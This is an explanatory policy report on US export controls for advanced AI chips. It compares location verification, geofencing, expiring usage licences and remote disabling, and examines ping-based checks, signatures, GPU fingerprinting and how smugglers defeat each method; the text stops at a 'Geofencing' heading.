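# Location Verification and Remote Disabling of AI Chips as a Lever Held by One Government

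## What is being proposed, and what problem is it meant to solve?

AI chips are the processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence systems. Since 2022 the United States has required official permission for sales of the most advanced ones to China and several other countries, but large numbers have reached China without it. The proposed remedy that has gone furthest in Washington is location verification, which lets an outside party check where a chip is. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Other proposals would go beyond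 tracking, either by making a chip run only while its owner keeps renewing a permission or by letting someone switch it off remotely.

### The chips and the export rules

An AI chip, also called an accelerator, does a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. Training and running a modern AI model both consist mostly of that arithmetic. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images on screens. The export rules target data-centre models such as Nvidia's H100, not the standard cards in gaming computers (AI Frontiers, *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2025).

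A handful of American firms design most advanced AI chips, with Nvidia, in California, well ahead of the rest. These firms mostly leave manufacturing to foundries, above all the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, which made over 90 percent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Chinese firms, including Huawei, also design AI chips, but the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, finds that American chips perform better, come in larger supply and have more mature software. Years of AI code have been written for Nvidia's tools, so a laboratory that changes supplier has to rewrite or retest a good deal of it.

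Because so few companies design AI chips, a rule that binds them covers most of the world's supply. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, notes that the controls cover advanced chips made with US inputs and technology, so US jurisdiction also extends to chips that never enter the United States.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls chip exports according to what the item is, where it is going and who it is for. Advanced chips are classified as 3A090 and computers that contain them as 4A090; BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) also lists related entries for other products containing the same chips. Destinations fall into lettered groups, and the most relevant here is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. These include China and, for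 these purposes, Hong Kong, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). To send a controlled chip to a D:5 country or Macau, an exporter must apply to BIS for a licence, which BIS may refuse. The exporter also needs a licence if the customer's headquarters or ultimate parent company is in one of those places, wherever the chips would be located.

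The United States both loosened and tightened its export rules for AI chips in 2026. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China and Macau. In November, the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the ground that chips sent there run a higher-than-normal risk of ending up somewhere else. It calls the same chips "Super Intelligence" semiconductors, following an executive order that changed the official term for AI. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an outline by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists a similar new requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. An accelerator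 can stay in service for years, so the rules may change while a company is still using it.

### How a legally sold chip reaches a forbidden country

Diversion means moving a legally exported chip to a country or user that the export rules forbid. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, IAPS researcher Erich Grunewald described the usual route, in which a shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia imports the GPUs legally, smugglers relabel them and ship them to China, and the shell company disappears. Until November 2026, that first export generally needed no licence if the buyer was Malaysian. A shipment can contain anywhere from a handful of chips to 10,000. C4ADS traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. AI Frontiers cites a Bloomberg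 report that more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia within six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

The controls cover re-exports and transfers within a country as well as the first shipment, but BIS has no dependable way of detecting these later steps. An export file records what the seller knew about the buyer at the time of the sale, such as a name, an address and a stated use, and it isn't updated if the buyer resells the chips. In June 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was still recommending that BIS require notification of re-exports and changes of ownership (CNAS 2025). These records are especially weak against shell companies, which may have no one at their listed address by the time an inspector visits. The November 2026 rule requires more diligence about who owns and controls a customer, but that diligence still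 relies on documents the customer supplies.

By September 2026, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) had put its median estimate of AI chips smuggled to China through 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, and *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had called diversion "indisputable". The industry had disputed the problem for a while, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software to help combat smuggling (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026).

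A location check does not stop Chinese companies from renting computing abroad. A company can buy time on chips in a Malaysian data centre, and a check would find those chips at the location given in their paperwork. Another part of BIS's November rule addresses this by requiring a licence to supply chips to data centres that sell large volumes of computing to companies from D:5 countries or Macau.

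### Four things a feature could do

Suppose a cloud company in Johor, in southern Malaysia, has legally bought an H100 and installed it in its data centre. Engineers could add one or more of four functions to that chip.

With location verification, a trusted computer periodically checks that the chip is in or near Malaysia and logs the result. The chip works the same whatever the result. With geofencing, the chip stops or runs slowly outside a permitted area. With a usage licence, the chip needs a signed permission that expires after a set period, perhaps 90 days, and it stops or slows down if a new permission hasn't arrived by then. Remote disabling, which the press calls a kill switch, lets someone other than the owner send a command that stops the chip, wherever it is and whatever the date.

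On an ordinary day in Johor nobody could tell these apart. They come apart when something changes:

| Feature | Smugglers take the chip to Shenzhen | The data centre loses its outside connection | The chip stays in Johor, but the outside party wants its owner cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | It keeps running; the check shows a wrong location or gets no reply | It keeps running; the check fails until the line is back | It keeps running |
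| Geofencing | It stops or slows down | Depends on how the chip establishes its position | It keeps running, unless the outside party can redraw the permitted area |
| Usage licence | It runs until the expiry date, then stops if nobody renews | The same | The same |
| Remote disabling | It runs until someone learns of the move and gets a command through | It keeps running; no command can arrive | It stops at once |

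A location check only produces a lead, which someone then has to investigate. That is a problem when the responsible agency is, according to an AI Frontiers article, sorely underfunded. Geofencing is attractive because it needs no inspector, but the same article warns that a secure version may require more extensive changes to the chips.

A smuggler can defeat an off-switch by unplugging the network cable, because the command then never reaches the chip. A usage licence is much harder to escape, because a disconnected chip can't receive a renewal and stops working when its licence expires. Honest owners face the same risk. The Johor chip would stop working if an office forgot to renew its licence, the network failed for a long time or two governments quarrelled, even if nobody had stolen it.

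The last column matters most to a buyer who has no plans to smuggle anything. Location verification gives the outside party some information about that buyer. The usage licence and the off-switch give the outside party some control over the buyer's machines, as does a geofence if its boundary can be changed after the sale.

Public debate seldom separates these functions. In the summer of 2025 China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip and cited American experts as having revealed both location tracking and remote shutdown, in a statement quoted in Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025). Nvidia replied that its chips contained no kill switches and no backdoors (roughly, ways into a device that its owner has not agreed to). Transformer pointed out that the kind of tracking under discussion required neither. The trade press also mixes the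 functions together. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* lists geofencing as a way to *track* a chip, but in the same line defines it as a limit on the chip's behaviour. When supporters of location checks reassure people that iPhones already have such functions and that owners can even disable a stolen one remotely, they are defending a reporting feature by pointing to an off-switch. The comparison also overlooks who controls the off-switch, which for a stolen phone is the owner.

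The Act's supporters, for their part, can overstate its limits on kill switches. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which advocates for the bill, says the bill "explicitly forbids" them. But the passage it quotes doesn't forbid kill switches; it only provides that nobody may read the law as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

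Some of the blurring between tracking and disabling is probably understandable. A customer cannot easily tell whether a chip that reports its location can also be disabled remotely, and a maker that can add location reporting through an update to the chip's firmware (its built-in low-level software) might later be able to add remote disabling. According to Transformer, Nvidia sees tracking and backdoors as a single commercial problem, the loss of foreign customers' trust.

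### Signatures and secret keys

All four features depend on messages that nobody can forge. If a smuggler could fake a chip's replies, the location check would be worthless, and anyone who could fake a stop command could disable every chip with an off-switch. Digital signatures are the standard protection.

A digital signature relies on a pair of linked numbers, a secret key that stays with its holder and a public key that anyone can have. To sign a message, the holder feeds the message and the secret key into a formula, which produces the signature. Anyone with the public key can then run a checking formula on the message and the signature. The check passes only if the signature came from the matching secret key and nobody has altered the message since.

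RSA, one of the older schemes, is simple enough to try by hand. Suppose the secret key is 7 and the public key is the pair 3 and 33. To sign the message "4", the signer raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, then divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. To check it, anyone with the public key can raise 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, and divide by 33. The remainder is 4, the original message. Anyone could work out the 7 from numbers this small, but real RSA keys run to hundreds of digits, and nobody knows a practical way for today's computers to work out the secret key from the public one.

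In a location check, a server sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it. Because the number is new each time, an old reply cannot be reused. Engineers call this remote attestation when the chip uses it to prove its identity and the state of its software. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that, according to Nvidia's public documents, the key is on the silicon itself, where it is very small and difficult to remove. But Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary with physical access to the chip could potentially extract the key, after which another machine could reply in the chip's place. A valid signature on its own also shows only which key produced the reply, so the chip's location has to be established by other means.

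With a usage licence or a stop command, the signature goes to the chip instead of coming from it. Someone outside the data centre holds the secret key, and the chip stores only the public one. When an instruction arrives, the chip's circuits check the signature, and if it is valid, the instruction takes effect. The circuits do not check whether the instruction is lawful or sensible, or whether the signer had any right to the key.

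The party in that position is the key holder. Location verification has a less obvious key holder, which is whoever runs the server that decides which locations are acceptable. CSET names BIS, the chip designers and trusted third parties as candidates for knowing where each chip should be and checking that it is there. The reason to give anyone this position is to stop smuggling. But the feature would also be in chips exported to lawful buyers, including the chip in Johor, whose owner has broken no rule. So who would the key holder be, and what could they do to that owner, or to the owner's country, that has nothing to do with smuggling?

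## How can a chip prove where it is?

The leading method is ping-based location verification, which older papers call delay-based verification. A computer sends the chip a short message, called a ping, and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be, though it doesn't give the chip's position directly. A digital signature ties the reply to one particular chip.

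### One check, step by step

To check the location of the H100 in the Johor data centre, the verifier needs a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place. Singapore, just across the strait, is a good site for one. The landmark sends the chip a random number to sign and checks the reply against the chip's public key, as in any remote attestation. It also records when it sends the number and when the signature arrives.

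The signature is only useful if the landmark can identify the chip that the public key belongs to. Remote attestation makes this possible, starting at the factory, where the maker signs a certificate stating that a particular public key belongs to a particular genuine chip. Anyone who trusts the maker can check the certificate later. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an implementation plan with no named author, proposes keeping these credentials in a protected module on the chip.

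Most accelerators cannot connect directly to the internet, so an ordinary processor in the same server relays their messages. The plan requires that this processor be able to relay signatures but not produce them. Otherwise the landmark might be timing the processor's replies, and the accelerator could be anywhere.

Internet traffic is uneven, so the landmark repeats the exchange (the plan suggests about 20 times) and keeps only the fastest reply. Congestion can delay a reply, but nothing can make it arrive early, so the fastest one gives the tightest estimate.

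A single landmark can only establish that the chip is within some distance of it, which gives a circle on the map. Landmarks in other cities give their own circles, and the chip must be somewhere in the area where all the circles overlap. Some methods pick a single most likely point. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) cites work by Kohls and Diaz that searches for the position that best fits all the distance estimates. The overlap is safer to rely on for catching smugglers because it shows where the chip cannot be.

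*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes AI hardware with stronger protection against tampering, reverses the exchange. The device contacts the landmark, possibly without identifying itself, and works out its own position. It could then sign a statement as limited as "this device is in an allowable area". That would reveal less about the owner, but the checker would have to trust the device to calculate its position correctly, so the device would need much better physical protection than today's chips have.

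### Turning milliseconds into kilometres

Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about two-thirds of that, 200 km, in glass fibre. The message has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of round trip allows for at most 100 km of distance. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, give the general rule:

maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

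If the Johor chip answers the Singapore landmark in 3 milliseconds, it is within ½ × 3 ms × 200 km/ms = 300 km of Singapore, and no part of China is that close.

Suppose smugglers move the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore. Even over a straight cable, the signal would take 13 milliseconds each way, so the landmark could not receive a reply in less than 26 milliseconds. A real cable bends and passes through equipment that adds delay, so the reply would take longer.

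The smugglers can delay the reply by holding it back or sending it on a detour, but that only makes the chip look farther away. To make it look near, they would need a signal that travels faster than light does in fibre. A radio or satellite link can carry one, because signals travel through air and space at nearly 300 km per millisecond. But even at that speed, the round trip from Shenzhen takes more than 17 milliseconds, far longer than 3.

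A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow reply proves very little, because the chip may have moved, its owner may be delaying replies on purpose, or a cable may have failed and sent the traffic through another country. AI Frontiers points out that deliberate delay would tend to give a suspiciously large range of possible locations, perhaps the whole globe. This might itself alert a regulator, but it would only be a reason to look more closely. The unsigned plan would compare readings over hours or days and flag a chip only when the suspicious pattern persists.

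### When the border is close

This method is easy to use in Singapore, which is far from China, but much harder to use in Hanoi. Suppose a chip with paperwork for a Vietnamese data centre answers a Hanoi landmark in 5 milliseconds. It is then within 500 km of Hanoi, which rules out Shenzhen, about 860 km away. But Nanning, a Chinese city of several million people, is only about 330 km from Hanoi, and the border is roughly 140 km away. The reply would have to arrive in less than about 3.3 milliseconds to rule out Nanning, and in less than about 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China altogether.

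A second landmark in Vinh, about 260 km south of Hanoi, would narrow the area. If the chip answers it in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 km of Vinh, which rules out Nanning, about 540 km away. The two replies together still don't rule out a strip of China along the border, or the west coast of the Chinese island of Hainan, which is less than 400 km from both Hanoi and Vinh.

A landmark very close to the data centre would locate the chip precisely enough, because the reply could then be fast enough to shrink the circle to a few dozen kilometres. The unsigned plan therefore proposes a dense network of landmarks near the borders of restricted countries. An honest operator's data centre also needs a direct connection to the landmark. If its internet provider sends local traffic through a distant city, the slow reply will make the chip seem farther away than it is.

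### How precise is it in practice?

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study with the same title as the unsigned plan, puts the precision of these methods between about 10 and 1,000 km, depending on the technique and the network. In research in Europe cited by the unsigned plan, Kohls and colleagues located machines with a median error under 100 km, using 80 landmarks from a much larger network.

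Alpay and Alpay rented GPUs to test whether a customer could check a cloud company's claims without its help. In one test they timed signals from a rented machine, supposedly in Sofia, to 30 known points around the world. Each timing limited how far the machine could be from one of those points, and the tightest limit was 3,168 km. The timings ruled out 9 of 11 false locations, including New York and Mumbai, but were consistent with both Reykjavik and Sofia.

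For a newer Nvidia chip, the B200, the direction of measurement was reversed, and 169 devices on RIPE Atlas, a public network of measurement probes, timed their connections to the machine. One device reported a physically impossible, too-fast reply, probably because its registered location was wrong, and was excluded. Measurements from the other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations. The closest probe got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which means the machine was within 79 km of it. The same method could only place an older chip, the V100, within 270 km, because the nearest usable probe was farther away.

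So the distance to the nearest landmark matters much more than anything on the chip. These results also come from a handful of machines whose operators had no apparent reason to hide them, so they don't show how well the method would work against smugglers.

Real connections are slower than the theoretical limit, so a system that learns what delays are normal can draw smaller circles from the same timings. In the unsigned plan, landmarks ping one another and fit a curve that gives the greatest likely distance for each delay, with about 95 percent of the observed cases falling below it. Unlike the strict calculation, this method can place a chip too close to a landmark if its connection is unusually fast. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that smugglers could shorten their response times with dark fibre, meaning private use of spare cable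 that carries no other traffic. For example, if a curve fitted to normal traffic treated 26 milliseconds as 1,300 km, a chip in Shenzhen with an unusually direct cable to Singapore might seem to be in southern Vietnam.

Signals in dark fibre cannot travel faster than light, so this trick fails against the strict rule of 100 km per millisecond. A careful checker could use the fitted curve to choose which chips to examine and the strict rule to clear them.

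### Why not use GPS?

Satellite positioning is far more precise, down to about 3 metres in good conditions according to IAPS, and Semiconductor Engineering lists a GPS function built into the chip among the main approaches. It works well for phones and cars, but data centres are large buildings full of metal, and satellite signals are often too weak to get through the walls.

The more serious objection is that the receiver calculates and reports its own position, while the owner controls everything around it, including the signals that reach it. IAPS notes that someone can fake GPS signals with about $200 of equipment. Locating a chip from nearby mobile masts or Wi-Fi routers has the same problem, and would usually need an added antenna as well.

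Europe's Galileo satellites now offer digitally signed signals, which are harder to forge, and the unsigned plan suggests them as an extra check for data centres near borders. But a signed signal doesn't show that the antenna receiving it is anywhere near the chip, and the owner would still have to install that antenna.

### Inspectors, cameras and records

A government could also send inspectors to check a chip's location in person. CSET compared the alternatives by whether an outsider can confirm the result (verifiability), how closely the method fixes the chip's position (accuracy), how well it resists cheating (security), and how often it can be done (repeatability). CSET concluded that ping-based checks and physical inspections were the most feasible methods, ahead of inventory software, video inspections and asking owners to mail their chips back.

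The table applies the same four criteria. Its entries draw mainly on what Avellar and Grunewald report about each method and are not CSET's scores.

| Method | Verifiability | Accuracy | Security | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ping-based check | Good: the landmark does its own timing and checks the signature | Tens to hundreds of kilometres | Distance is very hard to fake; a stolen key is the main danger | As often as anyone likes, for chips that are online |
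| On-site inspection | Good, if the inspector tests the machines and doesn't just read labels | The exact rack | Staged equipment and false identities can fool a visitor | Poor: each visit takes staff, travel and money |
| Inventory tools | Weak where the owner supplies the records | The exact rack, if the records are true | Owners can forge documents; software helps if the chips sign their own entries | Very good |
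| Video check | Moderate: the inspector sees only what the camera shows | The room, if the video is genuine | Staged scenes and AI-generated video | Better than visits, but each session needs an inspector |

A recent criminal case suggests that inspections can be fooled. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald describe the alleged scheme, the conspirators filled a site with non-working replica servers, bearing manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for machines already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection.

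Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment works and look for tampered labels. They also suggest using serial numbers only for a first screening, then having a sample of powered-on chips sign a message, a test that an empty case with a convincing sticker would fail. The inspector's visit and the chip's signature are much stronger evidence together, because the visit shows that a machine is physically there and the signature shows which machine it is.

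Video is cheaper, and inspectors can make it harder to fake by unexpectedly asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code. Avellar and Grunewald would also have the cameras sign their footage. Nuclear inspectors already use sealed cameras in roughly this way between visits. But a nuclear site holds a limited number of items that rarely move, while a reseller may handle thousands of chips that are supposed to move.

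The two studies disagree about returning chips by post. CSET ranks it below ping-based checks, while Avellar and Grunewald rate both as highly effective. In their version, the government picks serial numbers at random and gives owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. An owner who claimed to hold a chip in Malaysia would struggle to get it back from Shenzhen in time. Data centres already remove chips that fail (about 0.45 percent a year in one study of 1,056 GPUs), so a few more removals might not disrupt them much. But the embassy would need secure storage and staff who can spot a fake, and the check would cover only the chips selected. The best argument for pings is probably that they can cover every connected chip every day.

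### What companies and researchers have built

Researchers have shown the ping method working on H100s. According to Transformer, the demonstration used Google's cloud servers as landmarks, so it didn't need a purpose-built network. Avellar and Grunewald call it "rudimentary", and neither account gives its precision. It showed that an H100 can answer a timed challenge, but not that the system would work across thousands of data centres with owners who want to cheat.

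The nearest thing to a product is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia presents it, in a technical post from May 2026, mainly as a way for data-centre operators to look after their machines. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on the servers that hold the GPUs. The agent collects readings such as power use, temperature, memory traffic and hardware errors, and sends them to a cloud service run by Nvidia. Nvidia has published the agent's source code and says it only reads data and does not change the machine's settings.

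The service also uses remote attestation. Each GPU measures its own firmware and configuration and signs the measurements with a key that traces back to Nvidia. A separate Nvidia service compares them with expected values and returns a pass or a fail, daily or when the operator asks. A pass shows that the GPU is genuine and its firmware is unaltered, but not where the GPU is.

An Nvidia official told reporters that the software would use communication delays with Nvidia's own servers to determine location, according to TRT World. This is the ping method, with Nvidia's servers as the landmarks. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes the expected accuracy only as similar to that of other internet-based location services, and Nvidia's technical post doesn't explain the location function at all. When Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory for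 some foreign cloud companies, TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) noted that the company had not said how it would verify location during government audits. An outsider therefore can't tell whether Nvidia uses the strict speed-of-light rule, a fitted curve or something weaker.

Another gap is that Fleet Intelligence offers attestation only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. It can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, so the H100 in Johor could appear on its operator's dashboard without ever signing anything to prove which chip it is. The limit seems to be in Nvidia's service rather than the hardware, since the H100 demonstration relied on the chip's ability to sign. TRT World reported that Nvidia was exploring support for older generations.

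Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That figure doesn't show how many can attest, or how many are in places where smuggling is common. It also doesn't mean Nvidia knows where they all are. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer who used the software.

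Most of those installations were presumably voluntary, which limits what can be learned from them about smuggling. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs pointed out that an operator with something to hide could decline to install the program. Jacobs also wrote that the software cannot switch a GPU off, so it is location verification and not remote disabling.

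### How a check can fail

**Stolen keys.** If someone copied the Johor chip's secret key, a machine near Singapore could use it to answer in time while the chip itself worked in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel warn that the key could be extracted because Nvidia did not design the confidential-computing functions that protect it to withstand advanced physical attacks.

Every chip has its own key, so a smuggler with 10,000 GPUs would have to extract 10,000 keys and have something near the landmark to answer for each chip. A government could do this for a few important machines, but it seems a poor way to hide a whole data centre unless someone finds a software flaw that exposes many keys at once or steals the issuing company's records. Better physical protection for the keys would help, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* argues, but it requires changing the hardware, so it wouldn't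 protect chips already in use.

Even without a stolen key, another chip could answer for one that has been moved. If the landmark accepts a reply from any genuine H100 at the Johor address, one chip that stayed behind could answer every time for a hundred that had left. The check therefore has to identify each chip by its own key, which requires a reliable list of which chips should be where. IAPS and the unsigned plan both recommend a central register of chips for this reason.

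Avellar and Grunewald note that someone who controls a landmark can falsify its timings. Using many landmarks with different operators makes this harder, and some methods for combining their measurements still give the right answer when a minority of landmarks report false timings.

An offline chip can't answer a ping, so the method can't detect anything while chips are being shipped or stored, as Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge. This gap is serious because smuggling typically happens in transit, according to Transformer. The landmark would not detect a chip leaving Malaysia. At best, it would detect weeks later that a chip that should have come online had not.

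Some lawful chips are offline too, such as spares in storage and chips in some government and military data centres that deliberately have no internet connection. A firewall (software or equipment that blocks unwanted traffic) also normally blocks outside pings, so even a willing owner has to change the network settings before a chip can answer them.

A smuggler has no reason to let a diverted chip contact a landmark server. Most smuggled chips would probably stop answering, or never start, rather than report from Shenzhen. The speed-of-light calculation requires a timed reply, so it may be unusable in most smuggling cases.

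The people running the check would then have to decide how to treat chips that don't respond. If 100,000 GPUs failed at the 0.45 percent annual rate mentioned above, about 450 would stop responding each year because of ordinary hardware failure, and network faults and resales would add more. Each owner would need to explain why a chip had stopped responding, and a poor explanation would probably call for a visit. Without a rule that owners must keep their chips reachable or account for them, a smuggler could defeat the system by not responding to the check.

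### Fingerprints instead of keys

Chips of the same model differ very slightly because manufacturing is never perfectly uniform. To guard against stolen keys, Tee and Happel suggest identifying a GPU by these differences, which nobody can copy out of a chip the way they could copy a key.

The test makes different parts of the GPU race to add one to a shared counter. Tiny physical differences affect which part gets there first, and the order of arrival over many rounds forms the fingerprint. A number called a seed sets which threads (small streams of work) take part and how long each waits before racing. A different seed gives a different fingerprint, so an answer to one seed can't be reused for another. The maker would record each chip's fingerprints for many seeds before selling it. Later, a landmark would send one of those seeds, compare the answer with the record and time the reply.

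They tested this on 24 rented Nvidia H200s, with 2 seeds and 10 runs for each combination of GPU and seed, for 480 runs in total. They used 8 of every 10 runs as the record and checked whether the other 2 matched the right GPU. A single run matched the right GPU 98.8 percent of the time. Taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 98.5 to 100.

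That result is promising, but the trial was small. Picking one GPU out of 24 is much easier than picking one out of hundreds of thousands, and Tee and Happel say that a larger fleet would probably need more fingerprints per chip. They have not yet shown that a fingerprint stays the same after years of use, a long journey or a change in temperature. The trial also didn't include anyone trying to imitate a GPU. A smuggler might try to build a program that predicts the right answer, rather than offer the landmark a different H200 and hope for a match.

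Timing may be the hardest problem. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, which a landmark would have to subtract from the total to find the signal's travel time. A smuggler who could make the test run 1 percent faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to cover the 26-millisecond round trip between Singapore and Shenzhen. Tee and Happel recognise the danger in general terms, and mention overclocking (running a chip above its normal speed) as one way to gain time. The test would have to become much shorter, or its running time extremely predictable, before it could replace a signature in a check that depends on a few milliseconds.

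## How could a chip be limited or switched off from afar?

Even a perfect location check would not stop a chip smuggled to Shenzhen from running. That takes a mechanism inside the chip that blocks computation under set conditions, and the mechanism must withstand attempts to remove it by an owner with full physical access to the machine. The proposed designs differ in how hard they would be to break and in how much power they would give an outsider over an owner who has done nothing wrong.

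### A licence that runs down

The most detailed designs are for usage licences. In January 2024, RAND, an American research institute, and CNAS each proposed a version called offline licensing, in which the chip can check a licence without contacting anyone. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) turned the idea into a specific design that a firmware update might deliver. If a machine has no internet connection, its owner could email the regulator a list of chip identities and carry the licence to the machine on a memory stick.

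Petrie's licence is a small file containing one chip's identity, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, which are ticks of the signal that keeps a chip's circuits in step. The regulator signs the file with its secret key, and the chip's firmware contains the matching public key. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they track running time closely, which is enough if the aim is only to turn chips on or off. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, points out that a chip can enforce only what its hardware can count. It could enforce a limit on running time or on the number of operations, but not a rule such as "medical research only".

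Suppose the regulator wants to give the H100 in Johor 30 days of use, and the chip ticks 1.7 billion times a second. The allowance is then:

30 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.7 billion = about 4.4 million billion cycles

When a chip starts up with licence number 13, its firmware makes four checks. The identity in the licence must match the chip's own, the licence number must be higher than any the chip has already used, the allowance must be a sensible figure (not negative, for example), and the signature must match the regulator's public key. If all four pass, the chip permanently records that it has used number 13, loads the allowance into a meter and begins work. The meter falls by one with every tick and reaches zero after 30 days of continuous running. The chip then halts and looks for licence 14. If there isn't one, it reports that it has no licence and does no more computing.

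*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 mechanisms of this general kind, describes a gentler version from RAND in which an expired chip drops to 1 percent of its performance, which would be far too slow for serious AI work.

Petrie's meter empties when the power goes off. If a technician restarts the Johor machine on day 10, the owner forfeits 20 days and needs licence 14 at once. This inconveniences the owner but hinders smugglers much more, because a server must be switched off to be shipped to Shenzhen. The chip would arrive with an empty meter and start only if the smugglers had also brought unused licences made out to it.

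An honest data centre would want a few spare licences for each chip, or a power cut could shut it down. But a chip with 12 spares could run for almost a year after the regulator stopped issuing new ones. Petrie suggests that regulators could require attestation that a chip has used its old licences before they grant it more.

### Cheating the meter

The easiest attack is to replace the firmware with a version that has no meter. Modern AI chips guard against this with secure boot, which lets them start only if the maker has signed the firmware. They also need rollback protection, a counter that only goes up and blocks older versions, because otherwise an owner could reinstall genuine firmware from before the licensing rule. The maker's own mistakes are the weak point, because if the maker signs a flawed release, an owner can stop updating at that release and exploit the flaw indefinitely.

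An owner could also try to use one licence twice, so the record of used numbers has to be somewhere the owner cannot edit. Petrie suggests eFuses, microscopic fuses that a chip can blow but nobody can restore. He estimates that a chip may have only tens or hundreds available. Suppose there are 100 and each licence uses one. Monthly licences for five years would use 61, leaving enough for 39 restarts. A regulator could use fewer fuses by issuing longer licences, but then a smuggled chip that already had a licence could also run for longer.

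A chip without secure memory could instead generate a new random number at each start and wait for the regulator to sign it. Old licences would not match the new number, so the chip would need no record of them. However, it could no longer start without a reply from the regulator, so the scheme would lose much of its ability to work offline.

An attacker might also tamper with the meter's wiring or the circuit that halts the chip. Petrie accepts that a firmware version would be open to such physical attacks, but expects them to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets a similarly modest aim for firmware controls, to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work. That seems the right standard for export enforcement, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips and a laboratory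 that can unlock only a dozen gains little.

Stealing either of two secret keys would defeat the whole system. Anyone with the regulator's key could issue unlimited licences, and anyone with the chipmaker's signing key could produce firmware that ignores licences and still passes secure boot.

### Stopping on command and stopping on silence

A remote stop command would spare honest owners the trouble of renewals, but smugglers could evade it by taking the chip offline, or just by blocking the key holder's messages with a firewall.

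So a stop command works mainly against people who don't expect it. It could disable machines that a thief had left online, or those of a lawful customer who had no reason to prepare. After its first use, other owners would know to block it.

A licence expires even on a chip that nobody can reach, so *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* and Petrie's later work both treat expiry as the only dependable remote off-switch. Expiry also gives an outside key holder much more power than a stop command does, because the key holder can disable a chip by refusing to renew its licence. A stop command requires a signed order, and the owner may be able to keep a copy as evidence.

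If a country had 100,000 chips on 30-day licences, with renewal dates spread evenly and no spares, about 3,300 would stop each day once renewals ceased, and all of them would be off within a month. The owners would have received no order, perhaps just a message about a processing backlog.

A chip with a 30-day licence can run for at most 30 days after its last renewal. The chip cannot detect why a renewal has not arrived, so the limit is the same for a smuggler as for a hospital with a broken network cable. A one-day licence would stop stolen or smuggled chips sooner but leave the hospital only one day to fix its connection.

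The practical test for any proposal is therefore what the chip does when it receives no signal. By that test, several features that don't look like licences work the same way as licences.

### Geofencing

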